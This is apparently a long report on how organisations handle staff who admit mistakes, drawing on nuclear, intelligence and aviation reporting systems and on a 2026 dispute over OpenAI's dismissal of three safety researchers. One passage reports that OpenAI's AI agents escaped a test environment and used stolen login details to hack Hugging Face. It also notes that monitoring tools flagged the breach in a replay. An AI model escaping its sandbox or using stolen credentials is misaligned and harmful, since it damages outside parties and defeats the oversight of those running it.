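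Inspectors also found that TVA had not properly reviewed adverse employment actions, such as dismissals, at Watts Bar from November 2014 to August 2016. Before taking such an action, TVA was supposed to check whether it complied with the rules that protect employees and whether it would discourage others from speaking up, according to The Chattanoogan's *NRC Issues TVA Confirmatory Order*. The failure broke an order TVA had accepted in 2009 after similar problems. The NRC issued a new order in July 2017 with a long list of corrective actions, and it was still holding public meetings on TVA's progress in October 2018, according to the Southeast Compact Commission's *Public Meeting Held re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*. In 2020 the NRC proposed fines of about $900,000 over events during a 2015 start-up at the plant and inaccurate statements about them.

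### Two missing hard drives at Los Alamos

At Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, the fear did come from security measures. In March 1999 the laboratory fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist whom investigators suspected of spying for China. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear data, but never with espionage. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count in September 2000. Meanwhile, the Department of Energy, which owns the laboratory, appointed a "security czar" and required key staff to take polygraph tests.

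During this period, two hard drives disappeared, each about the size of a deck of cards. They held sensitive nuclear information for a team that disables nuclear devices in an emergency. Most of the timeline comes from Route Fifty's *Lawmakers grill Energy officials about missing data* (2000) and *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (Baker and Hamilton, 2000), a review by two former members of Congress.

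- May 7, 2000: With a wildfire approaching, a worker moves the team's kit to a safer vault and finds the bag for the drives empty. He fills it with drives from another kit.
- May 8: The fire forces staff to leave the laboratory.
- May 22: Staff return. They begin searching two days later.
- May 30: They establish that another laboratory doesn't have the drives.
- May 31 or June 1 (the accounts differ): The laboratory's director learns of the loss.
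- June 16: An employee finds both drives behind a photocopier, outside the vault but still in a secure area.

The rules required staff to report a loss within eight hours, but they took more than three weeks. The fire explains about two of those weeks. To explain the rest of the delay, some employees argued that the drives weren't "missing" until staff had ruled out an exercise at the other laboratory. Managers rejected this and said everyone knew the eight hours had started on May 7. Baker and Hamilton also found widespread confusion about who was responsible for the team's security, which may have left people unsure where to report the loss.

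Fear may also have caused the delay, but no official finding shows that it did. Baker and Hamilton chose not to interview anyone investigators had linked to the incident, so they could not ask the worker why he had kept quiet. They also could not rule out deliberate misconduct. They concluded that if someone had simply misplaced the drives, the error was unsurprising among staff who worked under muddled lines of authority and were "frightened or intimidated" by the response to earlier lapses.

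Baker and Hamilton were much firmer about the future, writing that once employees fear prison for a security error, any hope that they will volunteer information about lapses "is annihilated". They saw signs that staff were already becoming less candid towards the officials who inspected the laboratory.

In August 2000, Baker and Hamilton collected anonymous comments from staff. One employee said that a year earlier he would have tried to work with the security office, but now he was scared and wouldn't talk to anybody. Another recommended an amnesty, with a reasonable administrative penalty, for anyone who told the truth about the drives. A third recalled that three or four years before, the Energy Department's regional office had encouraged staff to report more security violations, but after reports rose sharply, officials "started coming after us".

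That last comment is the closest thing to a before-and-after account of reporting at Los Alamos. It is one person's memory, with no figures, from a meeting of people who were angry about the investigation. The sequence is still plausible, because a rise in reports looks like a fall in standards to anyone who doesn't know that the laboratory asked for more of them.

The response to the missing drives gave staff new reasons for caution. The laboratory suspended six officials over the delay, the Chicago Tribune (2000) reported. The FBI planned polygraph tests for 85 people with access to the vault, according to Route Fifty's *Disk drives found, but Los Alamos questions linger* (2000). A later scientific review found such tests too inaccurate to rely on for screening. Prosecutors closed the case in January 2002 without charging anyone, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Missing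 Computer Data at Los Alamos?* The investigation had lasted about 18 months, and the public still had no established account of how the drives got behind the copier.

Baker and Hamilton recommended dropping the "zero tolerance" policy on information security so that employees could report incidents without fear of undue reprisals. They also wanted tighter security, with encrypted drives, bar codes and a log of who took what from the vault. The log would have been particularly useful, because the laboratory could have learned who last had the drives without a confession. Encryption would have made the loss less dangerous, and so perhaps less frightening to report.

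The same complaint came up in 2004, when the laboratory again could not find some disks. Its director shut down work with removable drives and threatened to fire anyone who refused to follow stricter procedures. Union officials said that drives often went missing and that many employees didn't come forward because they feared retaliation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Procedures at Los Alamos Questioned*. Unions have their own reasons to criticize management, so their account is weak evidence of how often this happened. Investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed and that the inventory contained a clerical error, which somebody at the laboratory might have been able to explain at the start.

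### Whistleblowers and insider threat training

A 2011 order required federal agencies to set up insider threat programs but barred them from deterring lawful whistleblowing. In the dispute over whistleblowing that followed, critics said the training blurred the line between whistleblowers and insider threats.

Senator Charles Grassley, a longtime supporter of whistleblowers, asked the FBI for its training videos in December 2013 and received two. On April 4, 2014, FBI officials briefed Senate staff. Grassley told the Senate, in a speech quoted in Techdirt's *FBI Abruptly Walks Out On Senate Briefing*, that the head of the FBI's program had said whistleblowers must "register" to be protected, and that the program would then know to avoid them. The officials left about ten minutes into the briefing.

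The FBI's log of the meeting (2014) gives another version. A staffer opened by saying the videos did not distinguish insider threats from whistleblowers. The FBI's official replied that, as far as he knew, the bureau suspends any insider threat investigation of someone who turns out to be a whistleblower. He said he had come to discuss only the insider threat program, and the FBI wrote in the log that the staff had "badgered" him. Grassley's chief investigator, who was there, strongly disputed this in BuzzFeed's *Who was the first person to betray the United States?*. An FBI spokesman later called the matter a misunderstanding and said the bureau had no plans to register whistleblowers, according to *Intelligence security initiatives have chilling effect on federal whistleblowers, critics say*.

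In both versions, an insider threat program's staff must know who the whistleblowers are in order to leave them alone, but many whistleblowers depend on anonymity. An AI company would face the same problem if it promised that its security team would not investigate people who had reported mistakes through a confidential line. The team would need a list of those people, or someone outside the team would have to check each case against one.

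Training slides from the FBI (2014) list "spills", such as mishandling information or careless posts on social networks, as a category of threat alongside leaks. An employee who saw them could reasonably conclude that her own mistake belonged on the same list as a deliberate disclosure.

Monitoring raised a separate problem because it could pick up whistleblowers' protected disclosures. In June 2014, Wyden and Grassley (2014) wrote to James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, about plans to continuously monitor people with security clearances. Clapper replied in July that if staff came across a protected disclosure, there was "no intention" to report it to agency leaders under an insider threat program, as quoted in The Hill's *Falsehood shames Clapper, Brennan and pledge to protect whistleblowers*. He added that some safeguards were still being developed, according to the Office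 of Senator Chuck Grassley.

By then, routine counterintelligence monitoring at the CIA had already picked up communications about whistleblowing. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies had notified Clapper and Congress of this in March 2014. The public did not learn of it until 2018, from the inspector general's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community Delivers Declassified Congressional Notifications*. According to Just Security, the original notification described the monitoring as lawful but warned of a "chilling effect". The CIA did not have to target whistleblowers to pick up these communications, since software that monitors an agency's email also captures whistleblowers' messages.

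FBI managers deliberately used the label against a technician who had complained to senior executives. Two supervisors ordered him to stop going over their heads. In *Findings of Reasonable Grounds to Believe that an FBI Technician Suffered Reprisal*, sent to the bureau in July 2017, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that managers had then denied him a promotion, accused him of misconduct and labeled him an "insider threat". The misconduct allegations were unsubstantiated. The inspector general treated the denied promotion as a possible reprisal under the FBI's whistleblower rules, but noted that those rules did not count the label as a personnel action. A manager could therefore apply the label without triggering that protection.

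The government's clearest response came from the Office of Special Counsel, the agency that protects federal whistleblowers. In 2017, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, had complained about an Energy Department insider threat poster that read "every leak makes us weak" and did not mention the right to report wrongdoing. In early 2018, the office sent agencies three memos. In one, it warned that referring whistleblowers to an insider threat program "creates a false impression that they have engaged in misconduct", according to the watchdog group's *Insider Threat Programs Could Chill Whistleblowing, Agency Warns*. The Energy Department took the posters down.

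Later guidance is only partly better. The National Insider Threat Task Force wants whistleblower protection officials involved in programs, but the four topics that agencies must cover in training for cleared staff still don't include the right to blow the whistle. The Task Force also notes that some programs judge their training partly by how many reports they receive soon afterwards, which can't show who has decided to stay silent.

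Reviews can also overlook whether staff report their own mistakes. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General audited the FBI's insider threat program for the three years to March 2017 and compared it with the national standards. Those standards don't protect self-reports, so a program could pass such an audit even if its staff hid every mistake.

Monitoring at these agencies caught whistleblowers' messages, and at least one group of managers misused the insider threat label. The record doesn't show how many people kept quiet as a result. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 and the government's prosecutions of leakers would have frightened some potential whistleblowers even if no agency had started an insider threat program. Critiques such as ExposeFacts' *Insider Threat Program Training and Trump's War on Leaks* describe what the training teaches but don't measure how employees responded.

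### International guidance on safety and security culture

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international guidance for nuclear safety and security, has addressed the conflict more directly. Its 2008 guide to nuclear security culture says that safety and security share the aim of limiting risk and should reinforce each other. A 2010 report by the International Nuclear Safety Group, which advises the IAEA's director general, discusses where they conflict. Safety culture encourages people to share information widely so that others can learn from it, while security culture restricts information to those who need it, because an account of a weakness is also useful to an attacker.

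The proposed remedies are mostly organizational. Senior managers should take responsibility for both safety and security, so that neither department gets its way just because it acted first. The two departments should train and hold exercises together, and each should review the other's changes before they take effect. A new lock, for instance, might keep out an intruder but also delay an operator who has to reach a valve in an emergency, and the people who chose the lock may not have thought of that.

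This approach works well for locks because both departments can inspect the door. It is harder to apply to a report of a mistake, because the departments may disagree about who can read the report and what they can do to its author. The engineer at the AI company who misplaced a folder would benefit if the safety and security teams had agreed in advance how to handle her report, but less so if coordination meant that the safety team forwarded it straight to an investigator. The safety team could instead warn colleagues about the two confusing storage areas without naming her or saying what was in the folder.

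The IAEA's guidance is based on the judgment of experienced people in the industry, not on trials comparing plants that followed it with plants that didn't. The measures it recommends are sensible, but the guidance is weak evidence that they increase self-reports.

### Which lessons carry over to AI companies

An outside regulator with the power to interview staff did most to expose the trouble at Watts Bar, where managers hadn't acted on warnings raised through internal channels. No US agency has a comparable duty to ask engineers at AI companies whether they are afraid to speak. A company could hire an outside reviewer to ask them and publish the results, but it could also dismiss a reviewer it disliked. Watts Bar took years to recover even with a regulator, so an AI company that frightens its staff shouldn't expect a new policy to fix the problem quickly.

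The absence of a clearance system at AI companies has both advantages and drawbacks for error reporting. A government employee who loses a clearance may lose access to a whole field, whereas an engineer who leaves one AI company can often join another. Mishandling classified data can also be a crime, and people at Los Alamos feared prison. Most honest mistakes at an AI company break no criminal law, so the company can credibly promise not to treat them as crimes, which the laboratory couldn't do. But a clearance system provides written rules and a way to appeal, and a private company may offer its engineers neither.

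AI companies could apply several of these lessons without a regulator. TVA was supposed to check each dismissal for its effect on people's willingness to speak, and an AI company could have someone outside the employee's chain of command do the same. The CIA case suggests keeping messages to a confidential reporting line out of the monitoring system, since a promise not to misuse them is harder to believe once analysts have read them. The argument at Los Alamos over when the drives became "missing" is a reason to tell staff to report an item as soon as they can't find it, before they are sure it is gone.

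The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2021) has given similar advice to companies that run critical infrastructure. It says an organization needs a program that identifies anomalous behavior, and must also respond "in a way that fosters trust" and treats the workforce as a partner. That is difficult after a serious loss, as it was at Los Alamos, when politicians want someone punished and the people who could explain what happened are hiring lawyers. An AI company would do better to decide how it will treat honest reports before such a loss occurs.

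## The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for violating its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her was a mistake she had reported herself within minutes. If so, hers is the closest public case to the engineer deciding whether to mention that she copied a folder to the wrong place. But OpenAI disputes the researchers' version and hasn't published the details of its own.

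### What the researchers and OpenAI say

Korbak and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and Korbak was its technical point of contact. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

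OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. OpenAI replied the next day with an internal memo and a public statement. The statement said that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including a number of violations, but it didn't link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

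The researchers' accounts are more specific. They described the reasons OpenAI gave mostly in social media posts, and the explanations come mainly from the letter.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow OpenAI's policies as they then stood |
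| Balesni | "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" | He understood that senior people supported this work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes |

Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally. The quotation from Balesni comes from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by Koch and two co-authors that strongly sides with the researchers. All three researchers deny leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the news site The Information. They also say that colleagues were passing around an allegation about a shared board-level memo, and that the company never raised that allegation with them.

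Of the three, only Wang describes a self-report. Korbak and Balesni describe authorized work with outsiders, which is neither admitting a mistake nor whistleblowing. Their cases are more relevant to whether staff feel free to talk to evaluators than to whether an engineer would admit to mislabeling a batch of data.

The two sides may be talking partly about different things. OpenAI refers to its policies, while the letter repeatedly refers to "norms" and says that during the Hugging Face investigation "internal policies were being developed in real time". An employee can follow the habits of her workplace and still break a written rule. David Marx made a similar point about hospitals that don't enforce their own rules. If OpenAI had tolerated informal conversations with evaluators for months, the dismissals would have surprised people even if its written policy was clear.

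OpenAI's leaders had also signaled more openness. Koch recounts that on September 12 the chief executive, Sam Altman, called giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. On September 29, the company's president signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Neither gave staff permission to share whatever they liked, but an engineer who had heard about both and then learned of Korbak's account would have reason to ask which conversations with METR were still safe.

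### If Wang's account is accurate and complete

According to the letter, Wang had permission to use an executive's email account, which she had needed for recruiting. When she no longer needed access, she asked the IT department to remove it. IT didn't, and she couldn't remove it or log out herself. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own without showing whose they were. When she accidentally clicked on a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

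On this account, Wang is what CISA would call a mistaken insider, and the fault lay mainly in the system. She had tried to fix it before the error. She reported an access problem to the company that might have affected other people with delegated inboxes. She would probably pass James Reason's substitution test, since most people with two sets of messages in one inbox would eventually open the wrong one.

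A colleague who believed all this would learn that a quick and full admission doesn't necessarily protect the person who makes it. How much the colleague should read into the case depends on how OpenAI found out about the email, which the public accounts don't settle. If the company learned of it only because Wang reported it, her report supplied the evidence against her. If the mail system had already recorded the click, her report merely failed to help her.

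The earlier model, in which an employee reports a mistake if R < q × H, can show how large the effect might be. Suppose the only cost she cares about is losing her job, and she assumes that the company would dismiss anyone it caught hiding a mistake. Let p be the chance, in her mind, that the company dismisses her for reporting. The cost of dismissal then appears on both sides and cancels out, so she only has to compare p with q, the chance of discovery. She reports if

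p < q

For a misdirected file, q might be 0.6, and she would report even if she had become quite nervous about the company. For a mislabeled batch of training data, q might be 0.05, and she would keep quiet if she thought more than one honest report in 20 ended in dismissal. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a case like Wang's would most discourage reports of mistakes that leave little trace.

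A colleague might also draw narrower lessons. An executive's private messages are unusually sensitive, so an engineer with a bad dataset to report may think her case is different. Someone else might refuse delegated access to a manager's inbox, or keep asking IT to confirm in writing that it had removed the access. Either precaution would be sensible and wouldn't reduce error reporting at the company.

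OpenAI could check much of Wang's account against its own records. Her requests to IT and her message to the executive may still be on file, and the mail system may have logged which messages she opened and when. A single click followed within minutes by a report would fit her explanation much better than weeks of browsing would, though the records couldn't prove that the click was accidental.

### If OpenAI's account is right

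OpenAI's phrase "pattern of misconduct" could mean that each researcher broke the rules several times, or that the company saw similar conduct across the group. OpenAI has published no evidence that Wang did anything wrong apart from opening the email.

But suppose the company did find several knowing violations by each of the three. Wang's description of the email could still be true in every detail, but it would be incomplete, because the dismissal would also rest on other conduct, which a just culture wouldn't protect. An employee who knew the facts would learn that reporting one mistake doesn't excuse unrelated violations. She would have no more reason than before to hide an honest error of her own.

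According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, OpenAI reportedly dismissed the researchers after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. If this is right and also applies to Wang, OpenAI was looking at other conduct besides one email. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

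Disappearing messages, like suspicious code edits, are hard to interpret. Someone leaking secrets would want the messages to vanish, but many people who care about privacy use the same setting for everything. The setting also removes the best evidence, so OpenAI can't read the messages to check for secrets, and the researchers can't produce them to show there were none. A company could reasonably ban disappearing messages for work conversations if it told staff in advance.

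Even if every part of OpenAI's account were true, employees would still not know whether the company counted Wang's prompt report in her favor when it dealt with the email. A company can have several good reasons to dismiss someone and still treat a self-report badly.

### Why a justified dismissal can still silence people

Colleagues react to what they know about a dismissal, which may be very little. At OpenAI, anyone outside the investigation could read a detailed account from Wang and a general one from the company. The internal memo may have told staff more than the public learned, but employees who hadn't seen the evidence still had to decide whom to trust. Even those who mostly trusted the company could reasonably become more cautious.

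Suppose a colleague thinks OpenAI's version is four times as likely to be true as Wang's, which gives Wang's a 20 percent chance. If Wang's version is true, she thinks there's a 50 percent chance that the company would treat her the same way. Her estimate of p is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. She would still report a misdirected file with a 60 percent chance of discovery, but not the mislabeled data with a 5 percent chance. The company would lose that second report even though she thinks it probably acted properly, and even if she is right.

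Employers nevertheless have good reasons to say little. A detailed public statement about a named person can invade her privacy, and if any of it is wrong, she may sue for defamation. If a former employee challenges a dismissal in court, her lawyers will treat any inconsistency in the company's stated reasons as a sign that the real reason was something else. In a case about sensitive information, explaining exactly what somebody mishandled could disclose it again. Silence is therefore weak evidence that a company has something to hide, because lawyers would also advise a company with a strong case to say little.

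These reasons apply less to statements about how a company will treat people in future. OpenAI could tell staff, without discussing Wang, that it will not dismiss anyone for an honest mistake reported promptly. It could also say which kinds of contact with evaluators need approval and from whom. Korbak and colleagues asked for something similar when they urged OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups so that "no one has to guess". Clearer rules would help OpenAI even if it was right about all three researchers, because other employees also have to talk to evaluators.

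Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. Companies often escort departing employees out to prevent them from taking files, and the CERT cases somewhat support the practice. But an escort also makes the person look dangerous to people at nearby desks, who may not distinguish a routine precaution from an accusation.

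### How strong the evidence of a chill is

The claim that the dismissals frightened other employees rests on the researchers' word. The letter says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak and to work in ways that used to be normal, and Wang wrote that the message to everyone still at OpenAI was "clear". The three know the company well and may have heard from friends there, but they no longer work there and have an obvious interest in the claim. Nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff or a count of error reports from before and after October 1.

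If reports of mistakes fell in October, it would be hard to tell whether the dismissals were responsible. OpenAI also disclosed the hidden recording device that month, as AsiaOne reported, and that alone could have made staff more guarded. A better test would be to ask employees what they would do about particular mistakes and why, ideally through an outside researcher who didn't tell managers who had said what.

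According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which is one sign of how openly staff had been willing to disagree. But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is very different from admitting a mistake alone, so a company's employees could argue publicly about safety and still rarely report their own errors.

None of these accounts shows that user activity monitoring, or any other part of an insider threat program, led to the dismissals, so the case also provides less evidence about such programs than it may seem to. Checking particular people's phones is part of investigating suspects, and such an investigation might begin with a leak, a colleague's complaint or an automated alert. Wang's case began, by her account, with a mistake and a conversation. The dismissals can illustrate the later part of the problem, when a company has learned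 of possible mishandling and has to decide how to interpret it.

### The letter from Congress

On October 29, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by November 13. According to Constantin, they wanted to know what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

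Full answers to the letter from members of Congress would fill many gaps in OpenAI's public account, but a letter, unlike a subpoena, can't compel a company to answer. The lawmakers called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers", which doesn't fit any of the three accounts well and fits Wang's least. If OpenAI answered only the questions about whistleblowing, it could leave out how it treats people who report their own errors.

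The letter also cites a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. On the day of the letter, OpenAI said that its new monitoring tools had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. The replay had the benefit of hindsight, but the result suggests that the employees had raised a problem the company could address. However, they were warning about other people's decisions rather than admitting their own mistakes.

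### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute two years earlier when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, as The Information reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, the main official reason was that Aschenbrenner had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers six months before. Aschenbrenner said he had removed the confidential information before sharing it, and that OpenAI pointed only to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence in 2027 or 2028.

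According to Mowshowitz's post, Aschenbrenner also said the company told him that he got "a firing and not a warning" because of a memo he had written about its security. This is his own account of a private conversation. If it is accurate, the company disciplined him over the document, and fired him rather than warning him because of the memo.

The earlier case is fairly similar to the one in 2026. In both, OpenAI gave the handling of information as its reason, and a researcher replied that he had removed the sensitive parts before sharing anything. Two such disputes may make employees more likely to believe the next person who complains, but the similarity doesn't show who was right in either. Many companies dismiss people for sharing documents, and those people often disagree with them about how sensitive the documents were.

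By Aschenbrenner's account, the company went back to a document that was six months old. This matters for self-reports because an employee who admits a mistake may wonder whether the admission will come up months later, after she has annoyed somebody over something else. A promise not to punish her now would not remove that worry.

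## Rules that protect a person who admits a mistake

Airlines record nearly everything a pilot does with an aircraft, yet pilots still file thousands of safety reports a month, many about their own mistakes. A company can therefore have both a monitoring team and a protected reporting channel. The channel depends on rules about who receives a report and what they may do with it, and it has failed at airlines where staff stopped trusting those rules.

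### How NASA handles a pilot's report

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which grew out of the 1974 crash near Dulles Airport, took its first reports on April 15, 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licenses, pays for the system but doesn't receive the reports. According to its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA won't ask NASA for them, and NASA won't release anything that could identify the people involved. The analysts are retired controllers and mechanics, and active and retired pilots. NASA doesn't let them hold ongoing jobs with the FAA, airlines or similar organizations.

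Suppose a pilot misunderstands an instruction and descends a thousand feet too low. She reports this to NASA on a form that includes a strip with her name and contact details. If the report describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with her name still attached. Otherwise, an analyst can use the strip to contact her with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the time, returns it to her as a receipt and keeps no copy. It also deletes any other details that could identify her or anyone she mentions.

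The FAA can't use her report, or anything derived from it, to take action against her. This use limitation wouldn't help much by itself if an air traffic controller had also seen the aircraft descend, because the FAA may act on what it learns elsewhere. So the FAA also offers a waiver of the penalty. It may still record a violation, but it won't fine her or suspend her license if:

- she broke the rule inadvertently
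- the event involved no crime, no accident and no sign that she is unqualified to fly
- the FAA hasn't found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- she can prove that she sent the report within 10 days of the event, or of when she knew or should have known about it

Because the FAA may record a violation even when it waives the penalty, a pilot can't count on the waiver twice in five years.

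For the pilot, filing a report works like insurance. In the earlier model, an employee reports a mistake if she expects reporting it to harm her less than hiding it. Here reporting does her almost no harm, since the FAA learns nothing about her from it, and it removes most of the penalty if the FAA finds out about the mistake some other way. This protection is worth more to her the more closely the FAA watches, so under this rule monitoring encourages candor, as supporters of close monitoring hope it will.

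NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* counts 106,087 reports in 2023, or about 408 per working day, compared with roughly 400 a month in the early days. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the total at more than 2.3 million and the usual intake at over 10,000 a month, although only 8,846 arrived in February 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 of those, and mechanics sent 260. NASA issued 36 safety alerts that month, about one for every 246 reports. An AI company that copied the system should expect to read many minor reports for each urgent one.

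The FAA says that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. The report totals are weaker evidence of candor than they look, because they include hazards that people merely observed. A pilot who files mainly for protection from penalties may also write as little as possible.

### Recording every flight without naming the pilot

Under flight data monitoring, an airline learns about errors whether or not the pilot reports them. Some aircraft recorders store more than 2,000 measurements, and the airline's software searches the data for events outside set limits, such as a descent faster than 1,000 feet per minute on approach. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) describes how US airlines keep this from becoming surveillance of individuals. During initial processing, the software hides anything that could identify the crew. A team that includes experienced pilots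 then decides whether each event was a real departure from normal flying, since an aircraft that seems to have drifted off course may have been switching to a parallel runway.

Only a "gatekeeper," usually a working captain chosen by the pilots' union, can connect an event to a crew. For a limited time, the gatekeeper can look up who was flying if the team needs information that isn't in the data. Nobody may contact a pilot about an event without the gatekeeper's agreement, and the gatekeeper normally makes the call.

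The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) bars the agency from using data from approved programs to punish airlines or their employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. By 2026, 57 operators had a program and four more were awaiting approval, according to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Program*. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, wrote to the FAA that year in support of the programs.

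Data without names can still change what people do. In *Pilots*, Gates gives a senior Alaska Airlines captain's account of a rule against using a Boeing 737's spoilers (wing panels that slow the aircraft) above 270 knots. The airline showed its pilots that they had broken the rule 45 times in a month, and the next month they broke it once. This is one captain's recollection, but the airline apparently got the result without naming anyone.

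An AI company could handle its file-transfer logs in the same way. Software would replace each employee's name with a code, security analysts would work on the coded events, and a gatekeeper outside the security team would hold the key to the codes. The method works much less well for screen recordings and captured chats, because an employee's name, colleagues and current project appear throughout them. A company that wants its monitoring to be anonymous therefore has a reason to record less.

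### Where the protections broke down

An AI company would probably receive the reports itself, as US airlines do under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). A pilot reports a mistake to the airline, and a committee with members from the airline, the union and the FAA decides whether to accept the report and what to fix. Under FAA guidance, airlines should not use accepted reports for discipline. By the end of 2008, more than 70 operators had nearly 170 of these programs, according to AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009).

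That same year, the pilots' programs at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways lapsed. Delta's had ended in 2006 and took more than two years to restore. At all four airlines, management and the union disagreed about how fairly the airline treated pilots who had reported. Each program needed unanimous renewal every two years, so either side could let it expire. The head of the Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, thought this made the programs too fragile. The safety chairman of ALPA wanted to keep some form of renewal because new managers have to earn trust again.

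The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009) found that pilots and airlines disagreed about whether an airline could discipline a pilot for a reported event if it had also learned of the event independently. At an AI company, an exception for independent information could remove all protection for people who report mistakes, since the logs show nearly every copy that anyone makes.

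The same audit describes a program that was arguably too generous. In January 2006, a contract mechanic in El Paso died while looking for an oil leak on an aircraft as two pilots ran its engine. Within a day the pilots asked for protection under their airline's program, and the committee accepted the case before the FAA knew the cause. The FAA's member of the committee, who had once flown for the same airline, later gave it information from a confidential complaint about the decision. The FAA excluded acts of "intentional disregard for safety" from the program, but it had never defined the phrase and offered only two examples. The inspector who complained thought the phrase applied to the pilots' conduct, but the committee disagreed.

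The auditors found that some committees regarded the program as an amnesty. Many pilots, however, saw even extra simulator training as a punishment. The auditors wanted the FAA to exclude accidents from the program because investigators look into every accident anyway, and the program exists to bring out what would otherwise stay hidden. By that reasoning, an AI company should be most generous about mistakes it may never discover without a report, such as mislabeled data.

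Courts can also override an airline's promise. After a Comair jet crashed on takeoff in Kentucky in 2006, killing 49 of the 50 people on board, a federal judge upheld an order to release the airline's safety reports because Congress had never passed a law to protect them. The Flight Safety Foundation and others estimated that such programs would lose about 98 percent of their information if people who reported faced prosecution and penalties. AeroSafety World gives no data to support that figure, and the foundation was campaigning for legal protection. An AI company can't bind a court either, but it can reduce the risk by deleting names early and routinely, as NASA does. It can't do this once it expects a lawsuit, because destroying evidence is illegal.

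Employers have sometimes damaged their own programs. Horizon Air's pilots' union alleged that managers misused flight data against a crew after a serious event in 2018, and that the entire monitoring team, including the company's representatives, then resigned. A spokeswoman for Horizon's parent company denied this and told Gates that the company didn't know who the crew members were. In Canada, most pilots at PAL Airlines don't routinely file safety reports because they fear retaliation, according to ALPA's *Flight Safety and Monitoring Programs*.

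According to the pilots' union, ALPA, the fear at PAL grew after a vice president at a sister company approved a pilot's dismissal based on the pilot's own report. ALPA was negotiating a contract with PAL and gives no counts, so its account may overstate the problem.

### Rules an AI company could adopt

NASA has no power to punish the pilots whose reports it receives, and a single company can't easily reproduce that separation. An outside body would be the most independent receiver, but it would hold sensitive technical details and could leak them. A reasonable compromise is a small internal office that answers to the board and whose staff don't also work for security or human resources. If somebody reports misplaced files, this office would immediately tell the security team what to lock and where, without saying who reported it. That only protects the reporter if the security team's logs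 use codes instead of names, because otherwise an analyst could quickly look up who she is.

For the same reason, a promise not to use the report as evidence would offer little protection. The company needs to waive punishment for the reported event itself, as the FAA does, even if it also learns of the event from another source. The waiver should cover quiet penalties as well as dismissal. ALPA points out that an airline can retaliate by refusing to promote a first officer to captain. The waiver should also stop a manager from bringing up the admission months later in a dispute about something else.

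The FAA's 10-day deadline would be far too long for model weights. Suppose a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) takes up 2,000 gigabytes, and the company limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes an hour. A thief would need 200 hours, or a little over eight days, to get all of it out. If the company learns of the mistake within 24 hours, the thief has at most 240 gigabytes, or 12 percent. A deadline of one day from when the person notices the mistake would therefore make sense for weights, and a longer one would work for mislabeled data.

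The El Paso case is a good argument for writing down exactly when a report goes to the security team. The criteria should be facts that two people could check, for example:

- the logs show another copy or destination that the person left out and can't explain
- somebody has opened or moved the misplaced material
- the person altered or deleted logs
- separate evidence points to theft, such as an undeclared business

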